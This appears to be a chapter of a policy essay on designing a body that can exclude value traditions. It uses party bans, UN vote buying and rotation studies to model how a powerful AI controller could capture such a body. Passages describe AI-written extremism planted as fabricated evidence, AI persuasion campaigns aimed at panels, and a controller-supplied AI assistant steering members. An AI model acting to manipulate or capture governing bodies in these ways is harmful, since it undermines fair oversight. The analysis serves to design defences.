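
Courts that can ban political parties are among the closest existing equivalents to a body that excludes values. In Germany and Turkey, the outcome of some of these courts' cases has depended on the size of the required majority.

Germany's Constitutional Court needs six of the eight judges in a senate to rule against a political party. In 2001 the federal government and both chambers of parliament asked it to ban the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD). It then emerged that the intelligence services had paid informants in the party's leadership, and that the applications quoted some of them as evidence. In 2003 four of the seven judges hearing the case wanted to continue, but three thought the state had made a fair trial impossible. Continuing also required six votes, so the case ended.

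The threshold worked well there because it let a minority stop an exclusion that rested partly on evidence from the accuser's own agents. A controller could produce such evidence against a rival tradition on a far larger scale by filling its meetings and publications with AI-written extremism and then quoting it. The body should require whoever proposes an exclusion to show that none of the evidence comes from people or systems they control.

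The second attempt to ban the NPD failed in 2017 for a different reason. The court found unanimously that the party wanted to abolish the democratic order but was too weak to have any prospect of succeeding. That test is sensible for a party, which does its worst damage by taking power, but it would be a poor one for the body, because followers of the torturers' creed could be far too few to threaten anyone else and still fill their own galaxy with victims.

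The current dispute concerns a strong party, the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD). The International Bar Association's *Germany reckons with constitutional power to ban parties following AfD election victory* reports that the AfD won 43 percent of the vote in the state of Saxony-Anhalt in September 2026. In June the Society for Civil Rights, a legal campaign group, had concluded from more than three million data points that a ban would probably succeed, and more than 1,000 lawyers and legal scholars then called for an application to ban the party. The Association observes that the election result hardened both sides, because supporters of a ban find it more urgent as the party grows, while opponents find it harder to justify.

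Experienced lawyers disagree about the likely outcome. Hans-Jürgen Papier, a former president of the court, believes a ban has no chance and seeking one is unwise, according to n-tv's *Ex-Verfassungsgerichtspräsident fordert Ende der AfD-Verbotsdebatte* (2026). In a May poll cited in Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*, 47 percent of respondents opposed a ban and 38 percent supported one.

No judge has yet had to vote on banning the AfD, because nobody has applied for a ban. Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026) explains that only the federal government, the Bundestag or the Bundesrat (the chamber of state governments) can apply, and that the court has banned just two parties in 75 years, both in the 1950s. In October the sociologist Gerald Knaus counted three votes missing in the Bundesrat, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Tausende bei Demos für AfD-Verbotsverfahren* (2026). Gaugele's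 *AfD-Regierungschef?* (2026) reports that by early December the federal justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, was calling for a systematic examination of the case.

The decision to apply for a ban is therefore an earlier vote, and the accused party can win influence over it. If the AfD's candidate becomes premier of Saxony-Anhalt, which Tageblatt describes as a real possibility, his government will cast that state's four votes in the Bundesrat. A controller could likewise avoid the body's two-thirds rule by ensuring that nobody entitled to propose its exclusion does so. Letting any small group of members open a case would help, because the controller would have to capture many more members to stop every such group.

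Turkey came closer to excluding a governing party. In 2008 the chief prosecutor accused the Justice and Development Party (AKP), which had won 47 percent of the vote the year before, of undermining the secular state, and asked the Constitutional Court to close it. Six of the eleven judges voted for closure, one short of the seven required. Four more wanted to cut the party's public funding, and the court halved that funding. Until 2001 closure had needed only a simple majority, so six votes would have been enough.

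People who think banning the party that nearly half the voters chose would have been a grave wrong can credit the higher threshold with preventing it, while people who blame the AKP for the later decline of Turkish democracy can fault the threshold for blocking the exclusion. In 2010 voters approved the party's constitutional changes, which enlarged the court from 11 members to 17 and raised the vote for closing a party to two-thirds. A tradition that survives a case by one vote has a strong reason to change the body before the next one. The founders should therefore make the body's size and threshold much harder to change than any single ruling.

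Neither country's bans were final in practice. The AKP's founders came largely from parties that the same court had closed, and they regrouped under a new name. A tradition that had lost its whole share of the future couldn't regroup like this, so a threshold high enough for a party ban is probably too low for the body.

### One member's veto

Poland-Lithuania's parliament required unanimity for over a century. From 1652 a single deputy could end a session by objecting, and the objection, known as the liberum veto, also cancelled everything the session had already agreed. Between 1573 and 1763 about a third of parliaments passed nothing, mostly because of the veto. Foreign ambassadors found it easy to pay one deputy to object. During the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, which ended in 1763, only one parliament passed any laws.

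Neighbouring powers came to value the paralysis. Russia and Prussia agreed in 1720 to preserve the Polish constitution as it was, and in 1768 Russia obtained a guarantee of the veto in Polish law. A reforming parliament abolished the veto in 1791, and Russia invaded the following year. By 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up the whole country.

Polish law let deputies get around the veto by forming a "confederation", whose parliament decided by majority. The reformers of 1791 used one, but so did Russia and its partners in 1773, to keep a single patriot from stopping the Polish parliament from approving the first partition. Those powers used the veto to block reforms and majority rule to pass what they wanted. A controller that could choose which rule applied to each case would have the same advantage, so the body's rules should fix the threshold for every kind of case before anyone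 brings one.

A UN Security Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no vote against it from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States. Any of these five permanent members can therefore block a resolution alone, while the ten elected members can block one only if seven of them refuse to support it. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution condemning its own invasion of Ukraine, which eleven members had supported while three abstained. The UN Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain only in votes on settling it peacefully, and members have rarely enforced this rule.

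The Banzhaf index badly understates a permanent member's power to block a UN Security Council resolution. A permanent member scores about 5 percent and an elected one about 0.5 percent. The permanent member's score is low only because the index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, and the other four permanent members rarely all agree under that assumption. A state that only wants to protect itself doesn't need their agreement.

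The great powers would not have joined the UN without the veto, and a controller might set the same condition for joining the body. The founders could instead offer it a suspensive veto, which only delays a decision, or a full veto that doesn't apply to cases about the controller's own values. They should be very reluctant to go further, because a veto is hard to withdraw. All five permanent members must ratify any amendment to the UN Charter, so each can block the abolition of its own veto. Since 2022 the General Assembly has met to debate every veto, which embarrasses the state that cast it but doesn't overturn the result.

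### Making exclusions easier to undo

Changing the threshold for an exclusion makes one of the controller's aims harder and the other easier, so no setting resists both. A designer has more freedom over what happens after an exclusion, because the vote needed to readmit a tradition can differ from the vote needed to exclude it.

Suppose a body of 40 members needs 27 votes to exclude a tradition and r votes to readmit it. Anyone who wants to keep the tradition out then needs at least 41 − r members to oppose readmission.

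| Votes needed to readmit | Votes the controller needs to keep a rival out | Votes it needs to bring its own values back |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 27 | 14 |
| 21 | 20 | 21 |
| 27 | 14 | 27 |

Requiring two-thirds for both exclusion and readmission is the worst choice for anyone who fears forced exclusions, even though it looks fair. A controller that once won 27 votes to exclude a rival could later lose 13 of them and still keep the rival out permanently. If 14 votes were enough to readmit, the controller would have to keep all 27 indefinitely. If it had a 90 percent chance of doing so at each review, the exclusion would have only a 35 percent chance of lasting through ten reviews.

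The low bar for readmission also helps excluded groups that ought to stay out, including a controller whose own values the body has rejected. If each review carried a 1 percent chance of readmitting the torturers by mistake, the chance of at least one mistake in a hundred reviews would be 63 percent. A simple majority of 21 is a reasonable compromise. The body could also return a share in instalments, starting with resources that can't be used to build weapons, so that a mistake showed up while someone could still reverse it.

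#### Expiry dates

An exclusion could instead lapse on a fixed date unless 27 members renew it. This has almost the same effect as readmission by 14 votes, with the advantage that nobody has to get the question onto the agenda. A controller that kept the subject from coming to a vote would then lose the exclusion it wanted to protect. Germany already has a rule of this kind. In January 2024 its Constitutional Court excluded the NPD, by then renamed Die Heimat, from public funding for six years, and extending the exclusion requires a new application.

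If exclusions expire often, mistakes again accumulate. With a renewal every six years, a permanent body would vote on the torturers more than 160,000 times in a million years. If the first renewal lasted six years and each later one lasted twice as long as the one before, the body would vote 17 times. With a 1 percent chance of a mistake at each vote, the chance of wrongly readmitting them would be about 16 percent. The early reviews, when people are most likely to notice that a ruling was bought, would still come close together. But anyone still controlling the body after the first few reviews would face very few more.

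Expiry dates work only if the excluded share still exists when the exclusion lapses, so they depend on the reserve that no member can draw on.

#### Who gains from deadlock

Any threshold above a simple majority will sometimes leave the body unable to decide, and a controller that benefits from deadlock only has to keep the members divided. Who benefits depends on what the rules require until the body decides.

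| If no side has enough votes | Who gains |
|---|---|
| The accused tradition keeps its share | A controller protecting its own values |
| The share stays frozen until the body decides | A controller attacking a rival |
| An existing exclusion lapses | Everyone the body has excluded, rightly or wrongly |

A time limit on the freeze removes much of the advantage in the second row, since the controller could then only delay its rival. The first row is harder to address, and Turkey's judges may have shown the best way to do it. Ten of the eleven wanted some penalty for the AKP but couldn't agree to close it, so they took half its funding. The body could likewise require 27 votes to exclude a set of values but only 21 to forbid a particular practice while leaving the tradition its share. A controller defending its digital workforce would then need 20 members on its side, instead of 14, to avoid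 any restriction.

The lower threshold for bans could also be abused. The controller could get 21 members to ban the one practice that a rival tradition exists for, such as teaching its faith to children, and so achieve most of the effect of an exclusion without the 27 votes. The founding list of grounds for exclusion should therefore limit bans too, and a tradition should be able to require 27 votes to ban a practice it considers essential.

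## Setting terms and rotation

Designers usually limit how long members serve so that nobody stays long enough for an outsider to win over. An outsider seeking control of the body may need years to learn what a member wants and earn her trust, and that work is lost when she leaves. But the outsider remains, so it can approach each new member and point to the earlier members it has paid.

### Rotation in a bribery experiment

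In *Staff Rotation*, Abbink (1999) tested rotation with a game played mostly by students in Bonn. In each of 30 rounds, a "firm" could send an "official" up to 9 units of play money, which tripled on arrival. If the official accepted, both ran a 0.3 percent risk of losing all their earnings. The official then chose between an honest decision, which paid each of them 36, and a corrupt one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30, and cost each of the 16 other participants 3.

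Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, found that rotation did not reduce the share of firms offering bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them. When the same firm and official played together throughout, the average bribe was 2.93 and officials chose the corrupt decision 43 percent of the time. When a computer paired them at random each round, those figures fell to 1.65 and 14 percent.

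I doubt that rotation would reduce bribery in the body as much as it did in Abbink's experiment. His firms paid first, so they had to trust an official they might not meet again. A controller can pay after the vote, so the member has to trust the controller, which will still be there. Abbink's players were also anonymous and learned nothing about other pairs, so no firm could become known for paying. He points out that bidders have bribed the people who choose Olympic host cities, although the two sides deal with each other only once.

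Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, analysed a player who stays in the game permanently and faces a series of opponents who each play once but can see all earlier play. If the opponents think there is some chance, however small, that this player always follows a particular strategy, a patient enough player can do almost as well as if it could bind itself to that strategy.

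A controller benefits from always paying its debts. Suppose it owes a departing member P and expects to gain g from a bought vote in every later term. If newcomers would refuse its offers after seeing it cheat, it saves P by cheating but loses future gains worth gδ/(1 − δ), where δ is the present value of a gain of 1 received a term later. With δ = 0.9, the controller does better to pay any debt below 9g. It has a motive to carry out threats for the same reason.

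This works only if newcomers can see the record. Secret payments are hard for them to check, but foreign aid is public.

### The price of a temporary seat

The ten elected members of the UN Security Council serve for two years and cannot stand again immediately. Five of the ten seats change hands each year. The winners of the 2026 elections will serve from January 2027 to the end of 2028, according to Security Council Report's *Security Council Elections 2026* (2026).

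Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth*, compared the aid developing countries received while they held a seat with the aid they received in other years, allowing for worldwide and regional trends. Between 1946 and 2001, US aid was 59 percent higher during membership. Between 1960 and 2001, UN development aid was 8 percent higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

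They then sorted the years into three groups by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the Security Council. In the busiest years, members received about 170 percent more US aid and 53 percent more UN aid than usual. In the quietest years, they received essentially nothing extra. Countries start campaigning for a seat years ahead, so they could hardly have timed their terms to coincide with a crisis.

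The aid also rose and fell with membership. Countries received no extra aid in the year before their election. US aid then rose by about half in the election year, reached about double its usual level in the second year of service, and returned nearly to normal after the term ended. The average gain was about $16 million a year from the United States and $1 million from the UN, rising to $45 million and $8 million in the busiest years.

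Most of the extra UN money came through UNICEF, the children's agency, whose directors had all been American. A member's UNICEF aid rose by 63 percent in a busy year. The United States may therefore have been paying members both directly and through an agency it influenced.

The largest percentages depend heavily on how years without aid are treated. Kuziemko and Werker used logarithms and counted zero aid as one dollar, so a country that went from nothing to a small grant showed an enormous rise. When they left out the years without aid, the US increase in the busiest years fell from about 170 percent to about 40 percent, and the UN increase fell to about 14 percent. Both increases were still statistically significant, though the UN one only weakly.

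### Prominence or votes

Donors might give the extra aid because of a country's prominence rather than its vote, since a seat lets a poor country bring its needs to the world's attention. Kuziemko and Werker reply that aid dropped soon after countries left the Council, although donors had not forgotten those countries' needs. That is a good point, but the Council attracts the most attention in the years when its votes matter most, so their comparison of busy and quiet years cannot fully separate the two explanations.

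They could not test whether aid changed votes, because nobody can observe how a country would have voted without the money. Sponsors also rarely call a vote they expect to lose. For example, the 2003 resolution to authorise the invasion of Iraq never came to a vote.

In *Bilateral or Multilateral*, Dreher, Lang and colleagues collected every member's vote on 2,530 proposed resolutions from 1946 to 2015. Temporary members that voted with the United States every time in a given year received about 42 percent more US aid, and their loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank were each about 51 percent larger. Members that disagreed even once received no clear increase in aid or loans. The difference between the two groups was clear for US aid and IMF loans, but could be due to chance for World Bank loans.

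Prominence alone would not explain why the money depended on how countries voted. But a government that was moving closer to Washington might have both voted with it and received more aid for that reason. Dreher and colleagues reduced this problem by controlling for how often each country agreed with the United States in the General Assembly, though they acknowledge that they could not rule it out. They also found no link between votes and loans at two development banks where the United States has less influence. I think payment for votes is the most likely explanation, as it was for Japan's aid to its whaling allies.

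Friends and critics of the United States received rewards through different channels. US aid to Tanzania, which often voted with Washington at the UN, rose from $38 million to $116 million when it joined the Council in 1975. Guinea, which routinely opposed the United States in the General Assembly, received only a modest increase in US aid, but its World Bank money rose by $145 million in the year it won its seat. Dreher and colleagues argue that the United States uses institutions whose decisions are harder to trace because the American public would object to open payments to unfriendly governments.

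A register of the controller's gifts to members' countries would therefore miss a lot, so investigators would also have to look for unusual benefits from anyone the controller influences, such as a development bank or a company that rents out computing power.

Two-year terms did not stop the vote buying, and the United States knew from them when to start and stop paying. The studies don't show whether it would have bought more votes if the same ten countries had kept their seats for decades, so rotation may still have helped.

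Rotating some seats can also protect the members who hold permanent ones. According to the Lowy Institute's *Why bother with a second class seat at the Security Council*, temporary seats lead ambitious states to compete for a turn on the Council instead of challenging the five permanent members' position. If the controller insists on a permanent seat on the body, rotating the other seats may make that seat more secure.

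### Who remembers how things work

New members need time to learn the work. The International Peace Institute's *Passing the Baton* (2024) summarises a private discussion in which diplomats said that elected members of the Security Council arrive without the permanent members' institutional memory. Brazil, for example, had last served more than a decade before its 2022–23 term. Some countries deliberately hand work on to their successors. Ireland and Norway drafted a resolution on aid to Syria that the Council adopted after they had left, and Brazil and Switzerland then took over the subject.

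When members have no such help, they rely on permanent staff. *Who Guards the "Guardians of the System"?* (Pauwelyn and Pelc, 2022) describes this reliance at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its trade disputes go first to panels appointed for a single case, and appeals used to go to an Appellate Body whose members served four years, renewable once. Permanent staff proposed the panellists and approved their claims for extra pay. The staff also wrote an issues paper before the panel first met, drafted its questions, sat in on its deliberations and usually wrote the first draft of the ruling. The guidelines allowed a panellist 34.5 days of work on a case, while the average case lasted 454 days.

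In the Appellate Body's early years, members did most of the drafting and staff sat behind them. As members came and went, the staff took seats at the table and took over the drafting. In December 2019 the body's chair called for the staff director, who had served since 2006, to resign, and accused him of steering members towards the rulings he preferred.

Pauwelyn and Pelc's analysis of writing style suggests that staff influenced the text of WTO panel rulings more than panellists did. A reply, *Are the Fingerprints of WTO Staff on Panel Rulings a Problem*, objects that style does not show who made the decision. The objection is fair, but whoever drafts an exclusion can still change whom it covers by choosing the wording.

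Fifteen US state legislatures limit members' terms, and the evidence on how this affects members' power is mixed. Laine Shay (2020) compared the rules of nearly all the lower chambers from 1981 to 2015 and found that the strictest limits were associated with an 11 percent increase in the powers given to the Speaker, who controls the agenda. OpenStax's *State Legislative Term Limits* cites research in which legislators under term limits consulted lobbyists more and felt they had lost power to governors and agencies. But The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Limits* reports that lobbyists had to win over sceptical newcomers every few years, and that there was little evidence that staff imposed their views.

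State legislators still serve for years, but a lottery panel serves for weeks and would depend far more on whoever briefs it. An AI assistant could become the most experienced participant, because it could have every past case on file and would never retire. If the controller supplied it, each rotation would increase the controller's advantage over the members. Pauwelyn and Pelc suggest term limits for staff, and the body could apply them to AI systems too, replacing each one with a rival developer's on a fixed schedule. Departing members could also brief their successors with no staff or AI present.

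### How long and in what order

A designer can combine these four arrangements, but each creates a different opening for the controller.

| Arrangement | Expertise | Dependence on staff and AI | What the controller can exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short terms | Members leave soon after learning the work | High | Frequent new members to approach |
| Long terms without renewal | High after the first years | Low | Years to cultivate each member |
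| Staggered replacement | Veterans can teach newcomers | Moderate | Veterans it has won over can recruit newcomers |
| Random recall from a standing pool | Good if the pool trains regularly | Moderate, since staff run things between cases | Years to work on the pool |

Short terms give someone who wants to control the body, and can wait, more chances to do so. Suppose each new group of members has a 5 percent chance of including enough people willing to sell a ruling. Over 20 years, two-year terms bring in ten groups, and the chance that at least one would sell is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 percent. Ten-year terms bring in two groups, and the chance is 10 percent. Long terms also allow more time to cultivate each group, but that extra time would have to make each group more than four times as likely to sell to cancel this advantage.

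Long terms work best without renewal. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights replaced renewable terms with single ones. Molbæk-Steensig, in *Judicial independence and impartiality*, found that judges then wrote more separate opinions criticising the states that had appointed them and fewer defending those states. The EU's own court still has renewable terms, and *Shaping the Bench* offers some evidence in their favour. Governments there do drop judges over ideology, even though the judges vote in secret, but they reappoint most of them because they value influence over colleagues. A controller might likewise value influential allies on this body, so I would still choose single terms.

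Staggered terms protect against a controller that gains power over appointments. Suppose it starts with no votes on a body of 40, where an exclusion takes 27. If all the terms end together, it can fill every seat in one round. If members serve ten years and four seats change each year, it needs four rounds to get the 14 votes that block an exclusion and seven to get the 27 that force one. Other governments would have several years to notice.

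Drawing members at random for each case makes it harder to know whom to win over in advance. The body could train 300 people, keep them on call for ten years and draw 40 for each case. A controller that had the support of 60 of the 300 would have only about a 1 percent chance of getting 14 of them onto a given panel. For an even chance, it would need the support of about 100. If the same 40 members sat permanently, it would need only 14.

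### Confirmation by a second panel

Another protection is to let an exclusion take effect only after a second panel, drawn later, confirms it. If 60 percent of humanity favours an exclusion, a panel of 105 has about a 1 in 10 chance of reaching the required 70 votes. If the second panel is independent and opinion has not changed, the chance that both vote to exclude is about 1 in 100 (0.097 × 0.097).

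Suppose the controller uses the interval to change the public's mind, or started before the first draw.

| Public support after persuasion | Chance that one panel excludes | Both, if persuasion comes between panels | Both, if it comes before the first panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (no change) | 9.7% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 65% | 40% | 4% | 16% |
| 70% | 80% | 8% | 64% |
| 75% | 98% | 9.5% | 96% |

If support rises to 75 percent between the panels, the second panel removes almost none of the original 1 in 10 risk. Exclusion is nearly certain if support is at 75 percent for both panels.

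The protection therefore depends on whether persuasion lasts. In the repeat survey by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 15 percent of AI's effect remained after five to ten months. If a campaign raised support from 60 to 75 percent just before the first panel and its effect faded at the same rate, support would be about 62 percent when the second panel met. The chance of both panels excluding would then be about 20 percent, compared with 96 percent if the effect had not faded. That is still about twenty times the risk without any persuasion.

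Some effects may last longer. In *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a University of Waterloo thesis, people talked with a chatbot built on GPT-3.5, a much older model. Arguments told as stories still had an effect after seven weeks, when other kinds did not, and some overall change remained at eighteen weeks. The organisers could make it harder for a controller to renew the effect in time for the second vote by picking the date of the second draw at random from the following five years and announcing it only shortly beforehand. An expiry date would force the controller to keep up its campaign even longer.

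A second panel, like a second chamber, makes exclusions easier to block. An exclusion that 70 percent of humanity supports would pass both panels 64 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for one panel. The lower pass rate mainly affects disputed cases such as the digital servants.

The second panel also cannot tell manipulation from a genuine change of mind, since good arguments can persuade people for a long time too. To check the public for manipulation, the organisers could compare people who use the controller's AI with similar people who do not, as the body would do for its own members. They could postpone the second vote if support had risen much faster among the users.

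## Four complete designs tested on the same two cases

Choices that look sensible one at a time can work badly together, so I combined them into four complete bodies and tested each on the same two cases. Nobody has proposed these exact designs, and the ratings, odds and prices are my own estimates. Each body needs votes from two-thirds of all its members to pass an exclusion.

| Body | Members | Votes to force an exclusion | Votes to block one |
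|---|---|---|---|
| States | 193 governments with equal votes | 129 | 65 |
| Lottery | 105 people | 70 | 36 |
| Experts | 40 people whom governments nominate, at most two per nationality | 27 | 14 |
| Two chambers | The 193 states and a lottery panel of 105 must both agree. A tradition with a guaranteed seat can delay the ruling for a year, and a second panel of 105 must then confirm it | 129 + 70 + 70 = 269 | 65 states, or 36 members of either panel |

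In the forced case, the controller asks the body to exclude a religion with 84 million followers, 1 percent of humanity. The religion has harsh punishments, and the controller calls it a creed of torture. In the blocked case, other members ask the body to exclude the controller's own plan to fill its share of the future with digital workers designed to enjoy serving.

I assume that half of humanity would exclude the religion and three-quarters would exclude the programme if nobody tried to influence them. An honest body should therefore spare the religion and exclude the programme.

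### 193 states with equal votes

The religion's followers live in many countries and form a majority in none, so no government speaks for them. To exclude the religion, the controller needs the votes of 129 governments, and buying them is probably the cheapest way to get them. At the rate Japan seems to have paid for votes on whaling, the votes of the 129 least populous states would cost about $13 billion a year. The controller might instead win over an existing bloc. Oweke used to represent 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, and a bloc of that size could pass an exclusion alone if it voted together. One warning sign would be governments suddenly taking a strong interest in the religion although few of their citizens follow it.

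To protect its own programme, the controller needs only 65 governments to decline to vote for the exclusion. A powerful country would spend less by threatening governments than by paying them, and might be able to prevent the vote altogether.

In April 2025 members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, voted 63 to 16 for a framework that would charge ships for their greenhouse gas emissions, according to gCaptain's *IMO Delays Adoption of Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year*. The United States opposed the framework and threatened its supporters with measures including sanctions, port fees and restrictions on visas and port access, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025). When members met in October to adopt the framework formally, Singapore proposed waiting a year and Saudi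 Arabia called for a vote on the delay. Members approved the delay by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to Ship Technology (2025).

In December 2026 the IMO again held no vote on the framework. Its Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, explained that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate later work (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026). Most countries still backed the framework, but the meeting approved a weaker outline as the basis for further talks (Carbon Brief, *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations*, 2026).

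Threats may not explain the whole change, since Dominguez also mentioned changes of government and unexpected conflicts. But a vote to postpone is easier to justify than a vote against, and 57 delegations were enough to postpone because abstentions did not count. In a body of 193 with the same rule and many abstentions, a controller could postpone its own case with fewer than the 65 governments it would need to defeat it.

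Observers could see the reversal because they had April's votes to compare with October's. The body could hold an early recorded vote so that observers could detect later reversals, but the controller would also learn from it which governments to pressure.

The way abstentions are counted can decide the final vote too. In April 2022 the UN General Assembly suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council by 93 votes to 24, with 58 abstentions (UN News, *UN General Assembly votes to suspend Russia from the Human Rights Council*, 2022). Russia had warned governments that it would regard even an abstention as an "unfriendly gesture" (Cyprus Mail, *Russia threatens consequences over UN vote on Human Rights Council*, 2022). The suspension needed two-thirds of those voting yes or no, so 78 votes would have been enough. If it had needed two-thirds of all members, it would have failed by 36 votes.

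If the body counts all its members, every government that stays away helps an accused controller. But if it counts only the votes cast, the controller can more easily exclude a religion that most governments have no reason to think about. At the 2022 turnout, the controller would need votes from 78 governments instead of 129.

### 105 people drawn by lot

An honest panel would nearly always reach the expected result. It would exclude the religion about one time in 2,400 and fail to exclude the controller's programme about one time in 50.

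The controller needs 70 members to vote to exclude the religion. Persuasion is its easiest route, because members arrive knowing little and depend on whoever briefs them. To protect its own programme, it needs 36 members to vote no or be absent, since an absence counts as a no. Once it knew their names, it could offer each of them a million dollars or frighten some into going home.

An observer could compare the panel's vote with an opinion poll. Suppose a poll finds that 75 percent of people would exclude the programme, but fewer than 70 panel members vote to do so. A gap that large would occur by chance only about one time in 50. The members may have changed their minds after hearing the evidence, so the gap would justify an investigation but not a new ruling.

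Unlike the other bodies, the panel doesn't exist until somebody calls it, so its members cannot bring a case. If the controller influences whoever calls panels, nobody may ever hear the case against the controller's programme.

### Forty nominated experts

A country that controls advanced AI can nominate two experts and press other governments over their nominees. It needs 27 votes to exclude the religion and 14 to protect its programme. Suppose that independent experts share the public's views, and that experts who depend on that country always vote its way.

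| Share of experts who depend on the controller | Chance of excluding the religion | Chance of blocking the case against its programme |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 10% |
| 10% | 8% | 43% |
| 20% | 21% | 79% |

Even with no dependent experts, the panel reaches the wrong result in the blocked case one time in ten, because chance affects a panel of 40 more than one of 105. If 10 percent of the members worked for big technology companies, as on the UN's AI panel, and all of them sided with the controller, the programme would survive 43 percent of the time.

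So the controller's easiest way to influence both cases is to shape who gets nominated, which it can do years earlier by funding the right people. The best evidence of this would be a record of that funding. Reporters can uncover one, as Ahmed did for the UN panel, but a body should not have to rely on them. It could publish the funding of everyone governments considered, so that outsiders could compare the nominees with the people governments passed over.

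### Two chambers and a second panel

To exclude the religion under this design, the controller has to win over 129 states and 70 members of each panel, more than a year apart. At the same prices, that would cost about $13 billion, nearly all of it for the states. The least expensive route is probably a long campaign to persuade governments and the public at once, and even that would be expensive.

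Anything that would block an exclusion in the states' body or the lottery body would also block it here. The controller can protect its programme by paying 36 members of either panel about $36 million in total. Forcing an exclusion here would therefore cost several hundred times as much as blocking one, compared with about ten times in the states' body and twice in the lottery body.

Decisions under this design might also become easier to block over time. Myerson and Diermeier (1999), in *Bicameralism and Its Consequences for the Internal Organization of Legislatures*, use a model of vote buying to show that dividing a legislature in two can encourage a chamber to create internal veto players or supermajority rules. Testa, in *Bicameralism*, warns of harmful gridlock, and of pressure groups that get their way when the chambers lack time to consider the consequences. A controller could cause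 such a shortage of time by sponsoring dozens of minor cases, so the body should limit how many it hears each year.

An observer should look at where a case fails. If public support for an exclusion is 75 percent, two honest panels would differ by more than 12 votes only about one time in 20. If the first panel gave 80 votes for the exclusion and the second gave 60, someone should find out what happened in between.

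### How each design holds up against each route

The table rates how open each design is to the six routes. Where the two cases differ, it gives both.

| Route | States | Lottery | Experts | Two chambers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding votes | Medium: its own vote, plus governments that rely on its AI for defence | Low: it cannot hold a seat | Medium: two nationals, plus its employees from other countries | Low to force, medium to block: dependent governments can stop a case but not pass one |
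| Choosing members | Low: each government picks its own delegate | Medium: local hosts decide who enters the draw | High: it nominates some members and can press other nominators | Medium: hosts can tilt the panels but not the states |
| Payment and threats | High: many small states have a lot to lose | High: private citizens have little protection once their names are out | High: it needs few members and can reward them years later | Low to force, high to block: 269 votes against 36 |
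| Persuasion and advice | Medium: delegates follow instructions, but ministers may use its AI advisers | High: members depend on their briefing | Medium: experts are harder to mislead, except about its own systems | Low to force, high to block: the effect must last for two panels, but one failed panel ends a case |
| Agenda control | High: governments can postpone a case without opposing it | High: outsiders call the panel and word the question | Medium: members know enough to challenge the wording | Low to force, high to block: a case can stall in three places |
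| Defiance | Medium: governments that voted for a ruling may help enforce it | High: the members have no power to enforce anything | High: the same applies to experts | Medium: states have to agree, so some may enforce |

I gave all three single-chamber bodies the same rating for payment because Louis-Sidois and Musolff showed that the cost of buying a decision grows much more slowly than the number of members.

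### Changing the assumptions

By default, the controller is a country, ballots are secret, persuasion is weak and rulings are final. The next table shows which design does best when only one of these assumptions changes.

| Assumption | Best in the forced case | Best in the blocked case |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion is weak | Two chambers | Lottery |
| Persuasion is strong | Two chambers | Experts, if fewer than one in seven depend on the controller |
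| Ballots are secret | Two chambers | Lottery |
| The controller can see the ballots | Two chambers | Experts who vote in public |
| The controller is a country | Two chambers | Lottery |
| The controller is a company with no seat | Two chambers | States |
| Rulings are final | Two chambers | Lottery |
| Rulings are reversible | Two chambers, with the lottery close behind | Lottery |

In every row, the two-chamber body protects the religion best, but another design restrains the controller better. Nearly all the changes in ranking happen in the blocked case.

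#### Weak or strong persuasion

Suppose the controller shifts public opinion in its favour by 2 points or by 10, and the effect lasts until a second panel meets.

| Shift | Religion excluded by one panel | By two panels | Programme survives one panel | Survives two panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04% | Under 0.01% | 2% | 4% |
| 2 points | 0.2% | Under 0.01% | 6% | 12% |
| 10 points | 10% | 1% | 60% | 84% |

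With a 10-point shift, the controller's programme survives review by a single lottery panel 60 percent of the time. An expert panel does equally badly when about one expert in seven depends on the controller. With a smaller share of dependent experts, the expert panel does better, provided its members resist persuasion. If persuasion is weak, a lottery panel does better than even an expert panel with no dependent members.

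#### Secret or watched ballots

If the controller can see how members voted, it can win a decision almost for free by promising to reward members whose votes turn out to be decisive, unless enough members cannot be bribed. In a single chamber, about a third of the members must be unbribable to save the religion, and about two-thirds must be unbribable to restrain the controller.

In the two-chamber design, the religion is safe if any one of the three groups has enough unbribable members, but the body can restrain the controller only if all three do.

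Publishing the votes would then help only if members answer to somebody. People drawn by lot don't, but experts have colleagues who can judge their reasons, and Dal Bó mentions professional peers as a desirable source of pressure on central bankers. Publishing an expert panel's votes works only if the governments that nominated its members cannot recall them.

#### A country or a company

A company cannot threaten governments with visa restrictions or port fees, as the United States did over shipping. It would have to buy small states' votes, which would cost far more than paying 36 lottery members. The states' body, one of the easiest for a controller to block in the first case, is therefore the hardest to block in this one.

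The expert body gets worse, because a leading AI company probably employs or funds more of the relevant experts than a government does. These changes reverse if the company's home government makes threats on its behalf, so a designer should treat a company with that backing as a country.

#### Reversible or final rulings

If an exclusion lapses unless a new lottery panel renews it, the controller has to win twice, just as it does when a second panel must confirm a ruling. After a 10-point shift, its chance of winning both votes is 1 percent in either arrangement. The religion would lose its share between the two votes but get it back from the reserve if the renewal failed. The two-chamber body has the states as an extra safeguard, but the lottery offers most of that protection with fewer points at which a ruling can be blocked.

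Reversible rulings also help in the blocked case if other members can bring it again. The controller would have a 60 percent chance of surviving one panel, which would be enough if rulings were final, but only a 22 percent chance of surviving three in a row.

### Who brings a case

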